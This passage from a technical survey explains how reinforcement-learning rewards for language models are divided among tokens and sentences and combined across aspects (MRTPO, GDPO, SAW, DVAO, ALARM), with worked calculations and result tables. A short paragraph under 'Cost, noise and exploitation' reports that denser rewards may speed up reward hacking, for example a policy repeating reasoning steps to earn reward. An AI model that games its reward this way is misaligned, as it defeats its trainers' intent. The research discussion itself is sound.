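λ sets how much the weights matter, and clipping limits extreme values. Because the weights are never negative, training still pushes every token in an answer in the same direction, as in standard GRPO. A false sentence in a good answer may receive extra credit, because the length of an influence vector doesn't depend on whether the sentence raised or lowered the score. In the example, the first sentence would get 75 per cent whether it helped or harmed the answer.

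Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B with PPO, using the same reward model for every version, so their comparisons test how the reward is divided. The table shows how often the full method won and lost against each alternative, according to two automated judges. Some of the wins are calculated from the losses and ties.

| Alternative | GPT-4o-mini: won, lost (%) | Reward-model judge: won, lost (%) |
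|---|---|---|
| One reward for the answer | 53.0, 36.5 | 51.1, 39.5 |
| Sentence shares only | 54.5, 35.4 | 49.5, 44.6 |
| Token shares only | 48.6, 41.6 | 52.2, 43.5 |

The full method won every comparison. But with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it beat the sentence-only version by more than it beat ordinary training. This result is therefore no evidence that dividing the reward by sentence improves answers on its own.

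The argument for sentence-level rewards is more about stability. Over the first 1,000 training steps, PPO's objective changed from step to step by an average of 0.0113 with one reward, 0.0062 with token shares, 0.0013 with sentence shares and 0.0010 with both. However, the reported spreads over three seeds, from 0.013 to 0.034, are larger than all four averages. Late in training, the token-only policy had drifted furthest from the starting model, and Chen and colleagues report that token-level methods can collapse at higher learning rates.

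### MRTPO: placing each reward on its own tokens

RED and S2T-RLHF both start from a score that has already merged several qualities. When the components are separate, each can be assigned to its own tokens. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) does this for computed rewards. Its method, MRTPO, builds on GDPO, a variant of GRPO. GDPO calculates a separate advantage for each reward, then gives every token in the answer the sum of these advantages.

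In the task of turning a question into an SQL database query, one reward checks the answer's format, one checks whether the query runs, and one checks whether it returns the right result. Suppose the policy formats its answer correctly but calls a table "telefone" when its real name is "phone". The format reward then has a positive advantage, and the other two have negative advantages. GDPO applies all three advantages to the whole answer, including its correct parts.

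MRTPO finds the tokens that matter for each of its three rewards by using the information behind them, which is the required format, the database's error message and a reference query. After the policy writes its answer from the ordinary prompt, the training program feeds the same answer through the policy again with all three pieces of information added to the prompt, then once more with one piece left out. Comparing these two runs shows how much that piece changes the policy's prediction at each token.

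If p and p′ are the two sets of next-token probabilities and m is their average, the relevance of token t to reward k is

q(k, t) = √(JS ÷ log 2), with JS = ½KL(p ‖ m) + ½KL(p′ ‖ m)

A position's relevance is 0 if the information makes no difference to the policy's prediction and 1 if the predictions with and without it have no token in common. Suppose the policy gives "phone" a probability of 0.9 and "telefone" 0.1 with the information, and the reverse without it. The relevance is then 0.73.

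Each reward's advantage Aₖ is then distributed according to relevance:

weight(k, t) = (1 − β) + β × q(k, t) ÷ average q for reward k

advantage of token t = A₁ × weight(1, t) + A₂ × weight(2, t) + …

Zhai and colleagues set β to 0.5, so every token keeps at least half of its ordinary share. The weights average 1 over the answer, which keeps the total credit for each reward the same as in GDPO. MRTPO phases in the weights over the first ten steps and limits the size of the reallocated part across each batch.

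To see the effect with two rewards, suppose the format reward has an advantage of +1 and the result reward has −1. GDPO adds them and gives every token 0, so the policy learns nothing. Now suppose the wrong table name is four times as relevant as average to the result and irrelevant to the format. Before the limit on reallocation, it receives

−1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 4) + 1 × 0.5 = −2.0

A format tag with the opposite relevance receives +2.0. The policy can then learn to keep the format and change the table name.

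Each check still scores the answer only once, so MRTPO adds no new rewards. It changes which parts of the answer get credit and leaves the checks and the rest of the algorithm the same. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over training runs. The tool-calling figures come from the "Live" part of a benchmark in which the model must choose a function and fill in its arguments.

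| Task and model | GRPO | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-SQL, 3B | 65.37 ± 1.18 | 67.32 ± 1.66 | 68.60 ± 0.15 |
| Text-to-SQL, 7B | 70.93 ± 0.32 | 71.55 ± 0.27 | 73.15 ± 0.19 |
| Instructions, Qwen3-4B | 61.12 ± 0.34 | 61.37 ± 0.77 | 62.54 ± 0.32 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.54 ± 0.62 | 56.67 ± 0.77 | 57.36 ± 0.63 |
| Tool calling, 1.5B | 64.80 ± 0.55 | 67.05 ± 2.40 | 68.66 ± 0.92 |
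| Tool calling, 3B | 69.31 ± 0.11 | 68.86 ± 0.41 | 69.58 ± 0.66 |

MRTPO has the highest average in every row. Its gains over GDPO are clearest for text-to-SQL with the 7B model and instruction following with Qwen3-4B. In the other four rows, the two methods' results overlap within one standard deviation.

Another test supports the explanation that the gain came from where the token weights were placed. When Zhai and colleagues shuffled the weights within each answer, the 7B model's text-to-SQL accuracy fell from 73.15 to 71.03 per cent, slightly below GDPO, so uneven weights alone did not help. Using one shared set of weights for all three rewards gave 72.56 per cent, so placing the weights separately for each reward worked better.

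The method can also locate some kinds of missing content. In instruction following, each constraint in the prompt has its own reward, and the training program replays the answer with that constraint removed from the prompt. If the answer lacks required quotation marks, the relevance moves to the opening token, where the first mark should have been. For a constraint on the closing phrase, about 40 per cent of the relevance falls on that phrase, which makes up 4 per cent of the answer.

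### Token rewards for finding documents

In generative retrieval, a model answers a search query by writing a document's identifier, such as its title and web address, one token at a time. A conventional reward depends only on whether the complete identifier leads to a relevant document. *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) adds a dense reward that scores each step by how closely the policy's internal state resembles that of a frozen model reading the correct identifier.

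The same token rewards work with either PPO or GRPO, so researchers can in principle keep the algorithm fixed and change only the density. The headline results instead compare GRPO with DDRO. The share of queries with the right document in first place was 3.56 per cent higher with GRPO on one benchmark and 3.99 per cent higher on another. But DDRO learns from pairwise relevance feedback without an explicit reward model, so these gains can't be credited to density alone. Zhao and colleagues also report improvements over other methods with sequence-level rewards.

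Their reward also differs from the redistribution methods by giving partial credit. An identifier that is correct until its last token can earn most of the credit and still lead to the wrong document. Partial credit may help the policy learn, but a higher token reward doesn't always mean a better search result.

### Cost, noise and exploitation

How much computation denser rewards add depends on how the method obtains its local scores. Wu and colleagues had to call the toxicity classifier once per sentence, but their three question-answering models added only about 1 per cent to training time. S2T-RLHF needs up to three extra scores per sentence, so a ten-sentence answer can require 31 scores instead of one. MRTPO makes each training step only 10 to 20 per cent longer because it skips any reward that is the same for all answers in a group, which leaves 12 to 21 per cent of the possible replays.

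Local scores can also be less reliable than the whole-answer scores they come from. RED depends on scores for unfinished texts, which have the inaccuracy already described. S2T-RLHF deletes single words, often leaving broken sentences, so a drop in score may reflect bad grammar more than the importance of the sentence. MRTPO depends on how the added information changes the policy's predictions. If a small model can't interpret an error message, its predictions won't show where the error is.

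Denser rewards may also speed up reward hacking, because a policy that learns faster from a scorer can also learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes faster. Zhai and colleagues note that more efficient training on checkable rewards makes it easier to optimize badly specified rewards. Chen and colleagues point out that redistributing a reward can't correct a reward model that prefers the wrong answers. Rewarding each step separately also gives the policy new ways to earn reward, such as repeating reasoning steps, as described in the previous section.

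### When density has helped

The largest benefit in these experiments came in tool calling with the 1.5B model, from the format reward, which depends only on a few tags that the policy rarely gets right at first. After ten training steps, the model trained with MRTPO produced the required format in 97 per cent of test cases, against 2 per cent with GDPO and 4 per cent with GRPO. The other reward, for choosing the right function and arguments, gives partial credit and rose early with all three methods.

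Much of this benefit was faster learning. GDPO learned the format later, and the final accuracies were close. On text-to-SQL with the 7B model, MRTPO passed GDPO's final accuracy at step 60 of 100 and still finished ahead. Denser rewards are therefore most useful when training time is limited, and an early comparison can overstate their lasting effect.

Zhai and colleagues also suggest that the gain grows with the number of rewards, because uniform credit then gives each token more advantage from checks unrelated to it. They cite gains of 2.4 and 3.2 points on IFBench, for policies trained with 5 to 13 constraints per prompt, compared with 1.3 and 1.6 points on text-to-SQL, which used three rewards. But IFBench is the most favourable of the instruction benchmarks, and the average gains across all of them were 1.2 and 0.7 points, no larger than on text-to-SQL.

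For a multi-aspect reward, the choice can differ by component. A format check, a database error or a constraint on the closing phrase concerns a few tokens, which MRTPO can find. A response's length depends on all its tokens equally, so Zhai and colleagues recommend spreading a length reward evenly across them. They have not tested rewards judged by a language model, such as rubric items. A learned honesty score would be even harder to assign to particular tokens, because a reward model usually provides no error message or reference answer to add to the prompt.

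## How are rewards on different scales added together?

If developers add raw rewards, the one with the largest numerical differences between answers largely determines which answer scores highest. They can put the rewards on a common scale by standardizing each one, which means subtracting its average over a group of answers and dividing by its standard deviation. But this discards the absolute size of the differences, so a gap of three tokens in one group can count as much as a gap of four hundred in another.

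### Solving the four-answer example

The answers A, B, C and D from the earlier example have honesty scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 and lengths of 200, 600, 300 and 500 tokens. Length is measured in tokens, while a score learned from comparisons has no fixed unit or zero point, so the two scales don't determine how many tokens should count as much as a given difference in honesty score.

Suppose the designers want short answers and subtract 0.01 per token. The raw sum for A is then 0.2 − 2.0 = −1.8. To standardize, they subtract the averages (0.35 points and 400 tokens) and divide by the sample standard deviations (0.129 points and 182.6 tokens). They reverse the sign of the length term so that shorter answers score higher.

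| Answer | Raw sum | Standardized honesty | Standardized length | Standardized sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.8 | −1.16 | +1.10 | −0.07 |
| B | −5.6 | +0.39 | −1.10 | −0.71 |
| C | −2.7 | −0.39 | +0.55 | +0.16 |
| D | −4.5 | +1.16 | −0.55 | +0.61 |

The least honest answer has the highest raw sum, because the length penalties differ by up to 4 points and the honesty scores by only 0.3. GRPO would turn these sums into advantages of 1.08, −1.14, 0.55 and −0.49. The length penalties alone would give 1.10, −1.10, 0.55 and −0.55, so the honesty score has almost no effect.

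After standardizing, the most honest answer wins. The calculation has not discovered what honesty is worth, however. It has replaced the price of 0.01 per token with another one:

implied price = 0.129 ÷ 182.6 = 0.0007 points per token

D ranks first at any exchange rate below 0.001, and A ranks first at any rate above it. The rate of 0.0007 results from how much these four answers happened to vary, not from anyone's choice, and another group of answers would produce a different rate.

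### What GRPO loses when it adds first

GRPO also standardizes rewards, but developers usually add them together first. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that GRPO can then optimize one objective to the detriment of the others, and reweights the rewards by their variances so that all contribute evenly. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, identifies a further problem that arises even when the rewards share a scale.

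Suppose two checks each give a reward of 0 or 1, and the policy writes two answers. If the first answer fails both checks, the total rewards are (0, 1) when the second passes one check and (0, 2) when it passes both. GRPO gives advantages of (−0.71, 0.71) in both cases, so the update is no stronger for passing two checks than for passing one.

GDPO standardizes each reward within the group before adding, then rescales the result over the whole batch of prompts:

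Aₖ = (reward k − its group mean) ÷ its group standard deviation

total = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …

final advantage = (total − batch mean) ÷ batch standard deviation

With equal weights, the totals for (0, 1) are still (−0.71, 0.71), because the check where the answers score the same contributes nothing. For (0, 2), each check contributes (−0.71, 0.71), so the totals are (−1.41, 1.41). The batch step keeps this two-to-one ratio between prompts and stops the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. Liu and colleagues found that training occasionally failed to converge without it. *C-MORAL* (2026), which applies GDPO to language models that modify molecules, also reports that the step matters for stable training.

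GDPO can also give different advantages to answers with equal total rewards. Suppose only the first of four answers passes one check, the second and third pass another, and the fourth passes neither. GRPO gives each of the first three an advantage of 0.5. GDPO gives 0.63 to the first and 0.37 to the second and third, because fewer answers passed the first one's check. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to continuous rewards in *BalCapRL*, where they train models to describe images and score each description for correctness, coverage and language. With the rest of the group fixed, adding the scores before normalizing them gives a description that scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 the same advantage as one that scores 0.6 on all three.

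Whether this is a fault depends on the weights. If they reflect exactly what the designers want, responses with equal totals should get equal advantages. The case for GDPO is stronger when the weights are rough guesses, as they often are.

GDPO doesn't recover every lost distinction either. Suppose two answers in a group of three pass only the first check and one passes only the second. With equal weights, GDPO gives all three an advantage of zero. Each answer's second reward is 1 minus its first, so the standardized rewards are exact opposites and cancel. Liu and colleagues mention this group but state that GDPO gives its answers non-zero advantages.

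### The tool-calling experiment

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on a task whose two rewards had different scales. The policy had to call software tools in a required format. The format reward was either 0 or 1. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names and arguments matched those in reference calls. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps on about 4,000 examples, with four answers per question. The table gives averages over five runs on the third version of the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a tool-use benchmark.

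| Model and training | Accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, none | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| 1.5B, GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3 | 0 |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |
| 3B, none | 31.9 | 58.4 |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9 | 82.2 |

The variant in the third row only subtracts the group mean. It also tells the two cases apart, giving (−0.5, 0.5) for totals of (0, 1) and (−1, 1) for (0, 2), but policies trained with it never learned the format. Liu and colleagues suggest that removing the division by the standard deviation makes training unstable. The different reward scales could also explain the failure. When four answers are equally correct and differ only in format, standard GRPO enlarges that difference to the same spread as in any other group. Without the division, it stays small compared with the differences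 of several points in groups where correctness varies.

A coding experiment used three rewards, for passing tests, staying within a length limit and running without errors. GDPO's pass rates were within 0.7 points of GRPO's on all four benchmarks. Its bug rates were 0.7 to 2.0 points lower, and fewer of its answers exceeded the length limit.

### When three tokens count as much as four hundred

Suppose the policy writes four more answers with the same honesty scores, but with lengths of 300, 303, 301 and 302 tokens. The standard deviation of length is now 1.29 tokens, so the longest answer loses 1.16 for its length, compared with 1.10 for the 600-token answer in the original group. One extra token can now cancel 0.1 points of honesty, which is more than before. Rescaling over the batch doesn't help, because it divides the honesty and length parts by the same number.

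This happens in ordinary training as the policy learns to score well on one of its rewards. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) give an example with four answers in *SAW*. One reward is almost at its maximum and varies by only ±0.05, which they treat as noise. Standardizing increases this variation to ±1.41, close to the ±1.73 from a reward that the policy is still learning, and two answers swap places in the ranking. Adding the rewards before standardizing can also fail, if the noise in one reward is about as large as a weak early signal in the other.

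*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives the minimum squared error of the estimated update for GRPO with a single reward. All else being equal, this minimum is inversely proportional to the reward's variance. If the reward's standard deviation shrinks to a tenth of its value, the variance shrinks to a hundredth and the minimum squared error becomes a hundred times larger.

Many programs add a small constant to each standard deviation. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken et al., 2026) relies on this constant to stabilize a reward that is nearly constant within a group. But the constant matters only when it is comparable in size to the spread, so a tiny one has almost no effect on a spread of 1.29 tokens. Developers could instead measure the spread once, over many answers. With a fixed value of 182.6 tokens, a difference of three tokens would count for only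 0.016. Developers would have to update the fixed value as the policy's answers changed.

### Mixed results from later tests

Several 2026 papers compare GDPO with adding the rewards first. The clearest support for GDPO comes from Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), who trained models without answer keys in *Two is better than one*. One reward, between 0 and 1, was the share of sampled answers that agreed with a given answer. The other measured the policy's confidence in its tokens, on a scale that depends on its vocabulary size. When they added the rewards first, the confidence reward had roughly ten times as much influence on the updates as the agreement reward, and accuracy fell. Standardizing each reward separately reduced the imbalance, but the policy still degenerated around step 240 without a further penalty. Chen and colleagues, who trained models to answer questions about images,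 report that training with GDPO gave about 2 per cent higher accuracy than GRPO on average.

GDPO's gains on tool calling are less certain. He et al. repeated the task and tested on a later version of the benchmark. With the 1.5B model, GDPO scored 33.8 per cent and GRPO 32.6 per cent, but with the 3B model GDPO scored lower, at 35.6 per cent against 36.3 per cent. Zhai et al. found the same pattern in their runs testing MRTPO.

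*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared GDPO with GRPO in training models to write code with seven rewards. GDPO's average pass rate was within 0.2 points of GRPO's at three model sizes and 1.6 points higher at the largest. Each reward lay between 0 and 1 before weighting, so GDPO had less of a mismatch in scale to correct.

The worst result for GDPO comes from Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*. They trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within a length limit. The figures are percentages, averaged over five benchmarks.

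| Training | 4B: correct | 4B: within limit | 8B: correct | 8B: within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 90.4 | 33.3 | 94.3 |
| Add, then standardize | 39.0 | 96.4 | 46.3 | 98.7 |
| Standardize, then add | 38.8 | 96.2 | 45.4 | 98.8 |
| GDPO | 13.4 | 97.8 | 14.7 | 100.0 |
| DVAO | 42.2 | 99.9 | 47.5 | 99.9 |

The models trained with GDPO kept to the limit but solved fewer problems than before training. Standardizing each reward separately can't be the whole cause, because the method in the third row does that too. As Jiang and colleagues describe the two methods, GDPO also rescales the advantages across the batch. When most advantages in the batch are zero, this step can make the remaining ones very large, which may have contributed to the failure. But Liu and colleagues found the same step helpful, and in their mathematics runs GDPO usually reached higher accuracy than GRPO. The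 failure may therefore depend on settings that differ between the two studies.

### Weights that change during training

SAW, the method that He and colleagues propose, gives less weight to a reward once its scores become uniform. It measures relative spread over the batch with the coefficient of variation (CV):

CV = standard deviation ÷ mean

weight of reward k = number of rewards × CVₖ ÷ sum of all CVs

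If 98 per cent of answers pass a format check and 30 per cent pass a correctness check, the coefficients of variation (CVs) are 0.14 and 1.53, and the weights are 0.17 and 1.83. Because its weight is small, noise in the format reward has little influence, even after standardizing.

Adding SAW to GDPO raised tool-calling accuracy from 33.8 to 34.0 per cent with the 1.5B model and from 35.6 to 36.6 per cent with the 3B model. On summaries, the score from a language model judge rose from 18.80 to 19.07 out of 20. He and colleagues averaged four evaluations of each model, so their results don't show how much scores would vary between training runs. SAW added less than 3 per cent to the time per step, while a rival method that compares the rewards' gradients added about 160 to 190 per cent.

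The CV depends on where a scale's zero is, which is arbitrary for scores learned from comparisons. In the four-answer example, the CV of honesty is 0.129 ÷ 0.35 = 0.37. Adding 5 to every honesty score lowers it to 0.02, and honesty would then have almost no effect under SAW. He and colleagues acknowledge that the measure changes with such shifts. They shift rewards with known bounds so that they start near zero, and suggest using the lowest score in the batch when the bounds are unknown. They tested only two rewards at a time.

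Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, start from GDPO and reduce each weight according to how much of the reward the policy already earns:

new weight = old weight × (1 − s)^γ

Here s is the average reward as a share of its possible range, and γ sets the strength of the effect. With γ = 1 and equal starting weights, the two checks above would get weights of 0.02 and 0.70. In mathematics, the method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, each based on one training run per method. The method needs each reward to have an upper and a lower bound, which a Bradley-Terry score doesn't have. It also assumes that a low reward can still rise. If faulty reference answers keep a correctness reward low, its weight will stay high even though the policy can't raise the reward.

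DVAO weights each standardized reward by its own standard deviation within the group. This cancels the division that standardizing introduced, leaving

advantage = (total − group mean of total) ÷ (w₁σ₁ + w₂σ₂ + …)

where σₖ is the standard deviation of reward k. A difference of three tokens stays small, but so does any other reward with a small numerical range. Jiang and colleagues assume that every reward already lies between 0 and 1. In the four-answer example, with 0.01 points per token, length would get 93 per cent of the weight and A would win again.

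CorrGRPO also keeps the raw total and changes only the divisor. The variance of a total is the sum of the rewards' variances and all their covariances, so a reward with a large range can dominate it. In an example from Hu and colleagues, one of three rewards accounts for 91 per cent of the sum. They replace the covariances with correlations, which don't depend on scale. This raised the average pass rate in coding by 0.8 to 4.2 points over GRPO. But the divisor is the same for every answer in a group, so it affects the size of the update and not the order of the answers, and CorrGRPO would also put A first.

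A more radical option is to keep only the order of the scores. *GOPO* (2026) replaces learned scores with evenly spaced ranks, because standardized scores are still sensitive to outliers and to errors in the reward model's scale. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and −30, standardizing leaves gaps of only 0.06 between the first three, while ranking keeps them a full step apart. However, ranks would make the problem of trivial differences worse, since an answer one token shorter than another would always rank a full step higher.

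### Flattening scores that are already good

All these methods rescale rewards in straight lines or by rank. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, argue that a learned score should also count for less as it rises. They choose a reference answer for each prompt and transform the score to

u = log σ(score − score of the reference answer)

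In the Bradley-Terry model, σ of this difference is the probability that a rater prefers the answer to the reference. Subtracting the reference's score sets a zero point, which the original score lacks, and cancels any constant that depends on the prompt. u rises almost one for one with the original score when that score is well below the reference's, and flattens out near zero when it is well above.

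Suppose two answers beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. Their raw scores differ by 2.3. With a drift penalty of β = 1, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^reward. The second answer's factor is 10 times the first's with raw scores, but only 1.01 times the first's after the transformation. A reader would hardly notice the difference between the two answers, and the reward model may not measure it reliably.

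Adding the transformed scores also favours answers that are adequate on every aspect. Consider two answers with these chances of beating the references for helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum of raw scores | Sum of transformed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | −0.21 |
| Uneven | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | −0.81 |

The raw sums, measured from the references, are equal because excellent harmlessness makes up for weak helpfulness. The transformed sum is 0.6 higher for the balanced answer. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the balanced answer's product of probabilities is e^0.6, or about 1.8, times as large. This product is the chance that the answer is good on both aspects only if the two judgements are independent for a given answer. If a confident tone influences both, the product does not give the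 right chance.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with PPO and two small reward models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. For harmlessness, the reference was the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the estimated 85th percentile of scores for the starting model's answers. The transformed sum improved the policy more than the raw sum at every strength of drift penalty they tried, as measured by a separate model that had not supplied the reward. Training on the raw sum usually sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness.

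A token count has no such probability, so to include length, developers would have to estimate one, such as the chance that a reader finds a given length acceptable. A pass-or-fail check needs a minimum value above zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and one failure would outweigh all the other rewards.

Standardizing each transformed score afterwards would undo much of the benefit. If every answer in a group has a probability between 0.99 and 0.999 of beating the honesty reference, the transformed scores differ by less than 0.01, but GDPO would enlarge those differences until the scores had a standard deviation of 1.

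## What happens when the components conflict?

When raising one component of a reward lowers another, the policy moves towards the answers with the highest total reward. These may not be what the designers wanted, because the outcome depends on both the weights and how easily the policy can raise each component. Developers can change the weights, leave a component out, count one component only when another is high enough, or set a limit on a component and use the training program to find the weight that enforces it.

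### Relevance against completeness

Wu and colleagues found that their three reward models for question answering conflicted. Extra background can make an answer more complete, but the relevance model may mark that background as irrelevant. They trained policies with three relevance weights, keeping the factuality weight at 0.5 and the completeness weight at 0.3. In the table, relevance is the share of clauses that the relevance model passed, factuality is the share of sentences that the factuality model passed, and completeness is an average score with no fixed scale.

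| Relevance weight | Tokens per answer | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 |
| 0.2 | 110 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 |

The rewards for a single sentence help explain the pattern. With a relevance weight of 0.4, a true sentence with two clauses marked irrelevant receives 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. With a weight of 0.2, it receives 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1, so the policy gains by including it. These scores come from the same models that supplied the reward, but the researchers also read the answers to 30 questions, and 24 fitted the pattern.

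The balance also shifted within a single run. The relevance score rose quickly for the first 250 steps and then fell, while completeness fell at first and then rose. Stopping at step 250 would have produced a policy that favoured relevance more than the final one did, with the same reward weights.

They then removed one reward model at a time. These figures come from a different set of questions.

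| Reward models used | Tokens per answer | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 102 | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 |
| No relevance model | 179 | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 |
| No factuality model | 78 | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 |
| No completeness model | 94 | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 |

Without the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of the source passages. Without the factuality model, it gave short, direct answers that ignored the passages and included many made-up facts, and its factuality score fell below the starting model's 0.735. Each component therefore limited a fault that the other two rewarded or did not penalize.

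Lowering the relevance weight raised factuality, but removing the relevance model lowered it, even though copied text should be accurate. The only irrelevant sentences in the factuality model's training data also had a marked factual error, so the model may have learned to treat irrelevance itself as a sign of error, which could explain the drop.

### Why a smaller weight may change little

Adjusting the relevance weight gave predictable control, but adjusting the weight of a length reward in Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments did not. Their policies earned 1 point for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward came close to its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first and recovered later.

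The researchers lowered the weight of the length reward for a seven-billion-parameter model to give correctness priority. The table gives percentages of answers on AIME, a mathematics competition. Before training, the model got 55.4 per cent of answers right and exceeded the length limit in 85.6 per cent.

| Length weight | GRPO: correct | GRPO: over limit | GDPO: correct | GDPO: over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
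| 1.0 | 50.2 | 2.1 | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 51.2 | 2.5 | 54.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 52.1 | 2.3 | 53.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 53.3 | 4.9 | 54.7 | 3.9 |

Halving the weight barely changed how many answers broke the limit. Even at a quarter of the original weight, the policies kept more than 95 per cent of their answers within the limit, and all of them solved fewer problems than the untrained model. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in difficulty. They say the policy optimises for the easier reward first, and only a very small weight makes up for that difference.

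A short calculation suggests a further reason. Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability p if it keeps to the limit and q if it writes more, and the length reward has weight w. A short answer then has an expected reward of p + w and a long one has q, so writing more pays only if

q − p > w

At w = 1, this is impossible. At w = 0.5, the extra length has to raise the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. Few problems are likely to meet that condition, because the untrained model wrote far longer answers than the GRPO policy in the first row and was only 5 points more accurate on average. Any weight from 0.5 to 1 therefore gives the policy much the same incentive. This calculation applies to raw sums. GDPO standardizes each reward before adding them, so the penalty for length varies from group to group.

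Developers can't always tell in advance which component will be easy. In the tool-calling task, He and colleagues observed that the format reward began to rise rapidly only around the time the correctness reward levelled off, after 25 to 30 steps, even though a correct format looks like an easier goal than a correct call.

### Keeping the aspect that disagrees least

Lai and colleagues try to avoid conflict before training starts. For each question, the starting policy generates two answers, one by always choosing the most probable token and the other by sampling. They count how often the holistic reward scores one answer higher while an aspect reward scores the other higher, and keep only the aspect with the fewest disagreements.

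For question answering, the candidates were factuality, relevance, completeness and token count, and factuality disagreed least. For translation, the grammar check disagreed less than language confidence or readability. The candidates included both learned rewards and computed metrics, and the one that disagreed least was a learned reward in one task and a computed metric in the other.

Selecting aspects that rarely disagree with the holistic reward helps screen out noise, because a random signal would disagree with it half the time. An aspect that often disagrees would also cancel part of the holistic reward's effect on the policy.

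However, agreement can't show which of the two scores is right when they differ. Suppose the holistic reward picks the better answer in 70 of 100 pairs. Aspect A disagrees with it in 20 pairs and is right in 5 of those, so it is right in 60 overall. Aspect B disagrees in 40 pairs and is right in 25 of those, so it is right in 80 overall. The rule would keep A, although B would correct far more of the holistic reward's mistakes. At the extreme, an aspect that never disagreed would rank every pair exactly as the holistic reward does.

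Lai and colleagues tested the rule by training separate policies with each candidate. The table shows each question-answering policy's average win rate against the other three, in per cent, with the spread over three runs. One set of win rates is based on the holistic reward's scores, and the other on judgments by gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model not used in training.

| Aspect added | Win rate by holistic reward | Win rate by gpt-3.5-turbo |
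|---|---|---|
| Factuality (selected) | 51.9 ± 1.7 | 54.7 ± 0.7 |
| Relevance | 46.9 ± 0.7 | 55.4 ± 1.1 |
| Completeness | 49.5 ± 0.8 | 45.0 ± 1.5 |
| Length | 51.7 ± 0.2 | 44.8 ± 1.3 |

The rule excluded the two aspects that did worst with the outside judge. It also excluded relevance, which did at least as well as factuality with that judge but worst of all with the holistic reward. The relevance result doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that the selected rewards lead on both measures. In translation, the outside judge's averages ranged only from 48.7 to 50.6 per cent, with spreads of 1.1 to 1.8, so the choice of aspect made no detectable difference.

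The length result shows the danger of using one score to both choose a component and judge the outcome. Adding a token count worked almost as well as adding factuality when measured by the holistic reward, but it was the worst choice when measured by the outside judge. Lai and colleagues attribute such gaps to flaws in the holistic reward, which may overvalue or overlook certain aspects. A bias towards length would fit this explanation, and if it were strong enough, the selection rule could have picked the token count.

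### ALARM's threshold

After selecting an aspect, ALARM also limits when it counts. The holistic score H, measured in standard deviations from the average, decides whether the policy receives the aspect reward. In the question-answering experiment, the total is

5 × H if H is below 0.6

5 × H + aspect reward if H is 0.6 or more

About 30 per cent of the starting policy's sampled answers reached the threshold. The holistic reward is meant to guide the policy to generally good answers, and the aspect is meant to help choose among them. A policy can't make up for a poor answer by filling it with true sentences.

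The drawback is that the reward jumps at the threshold. After the sigmoid transformation described earlier, each true sentence adds 0.62 and each false one 0.38. If a three-sentence answer moves from H = 0.59 to H = 0.61, its total rises by at least 1.2, of which the holistic score contributes only 0.1. A small error in the holistic score can therefore change the total reward substantially near the threshold.

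The threshold also requires scores to be comparable across prompts, but scores learned from comparisons are not. Nearly every answer may pass on some prompts and none on others. Developers could avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each prompt, for example one that passes the top 30 per cent of a group of answers.

In the main comparison, gpt-3.5-turbo judged four ways of training. The figures are win rates in per cent, with ties left out.

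| Training reward | Average against the other three | ALARM's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic reward only | 43.1 ± 1.8 | 59.1 ± 1.9 |
| Factuality reward only | 53.4 ± 4.2 | 49.2 ± 4.0 |
| Weighted sum of both | 49.4 ± 5.9 | 54.0 ± 5.9 |
| ALARM | 54.1 ± 2.2 | |

ALARM has the highest average, but the policy trained on factuality alone was slightly ahead of it in direct comparisons. If the spreads are standard deviations over the three runs, the uncertainty in an average is the spread divided by √3. ALARM's win rate over the holistic reward then has an uncertainty of about 1.1 points, so it is a clear win. Its 54.0 per cent win rate against the weighted sum has an uncertainty of about 3.4 points, so that lead could easily be chance. The experiment is good evidence that ALARM improved on this holistic reward, but not that the threshold helped.

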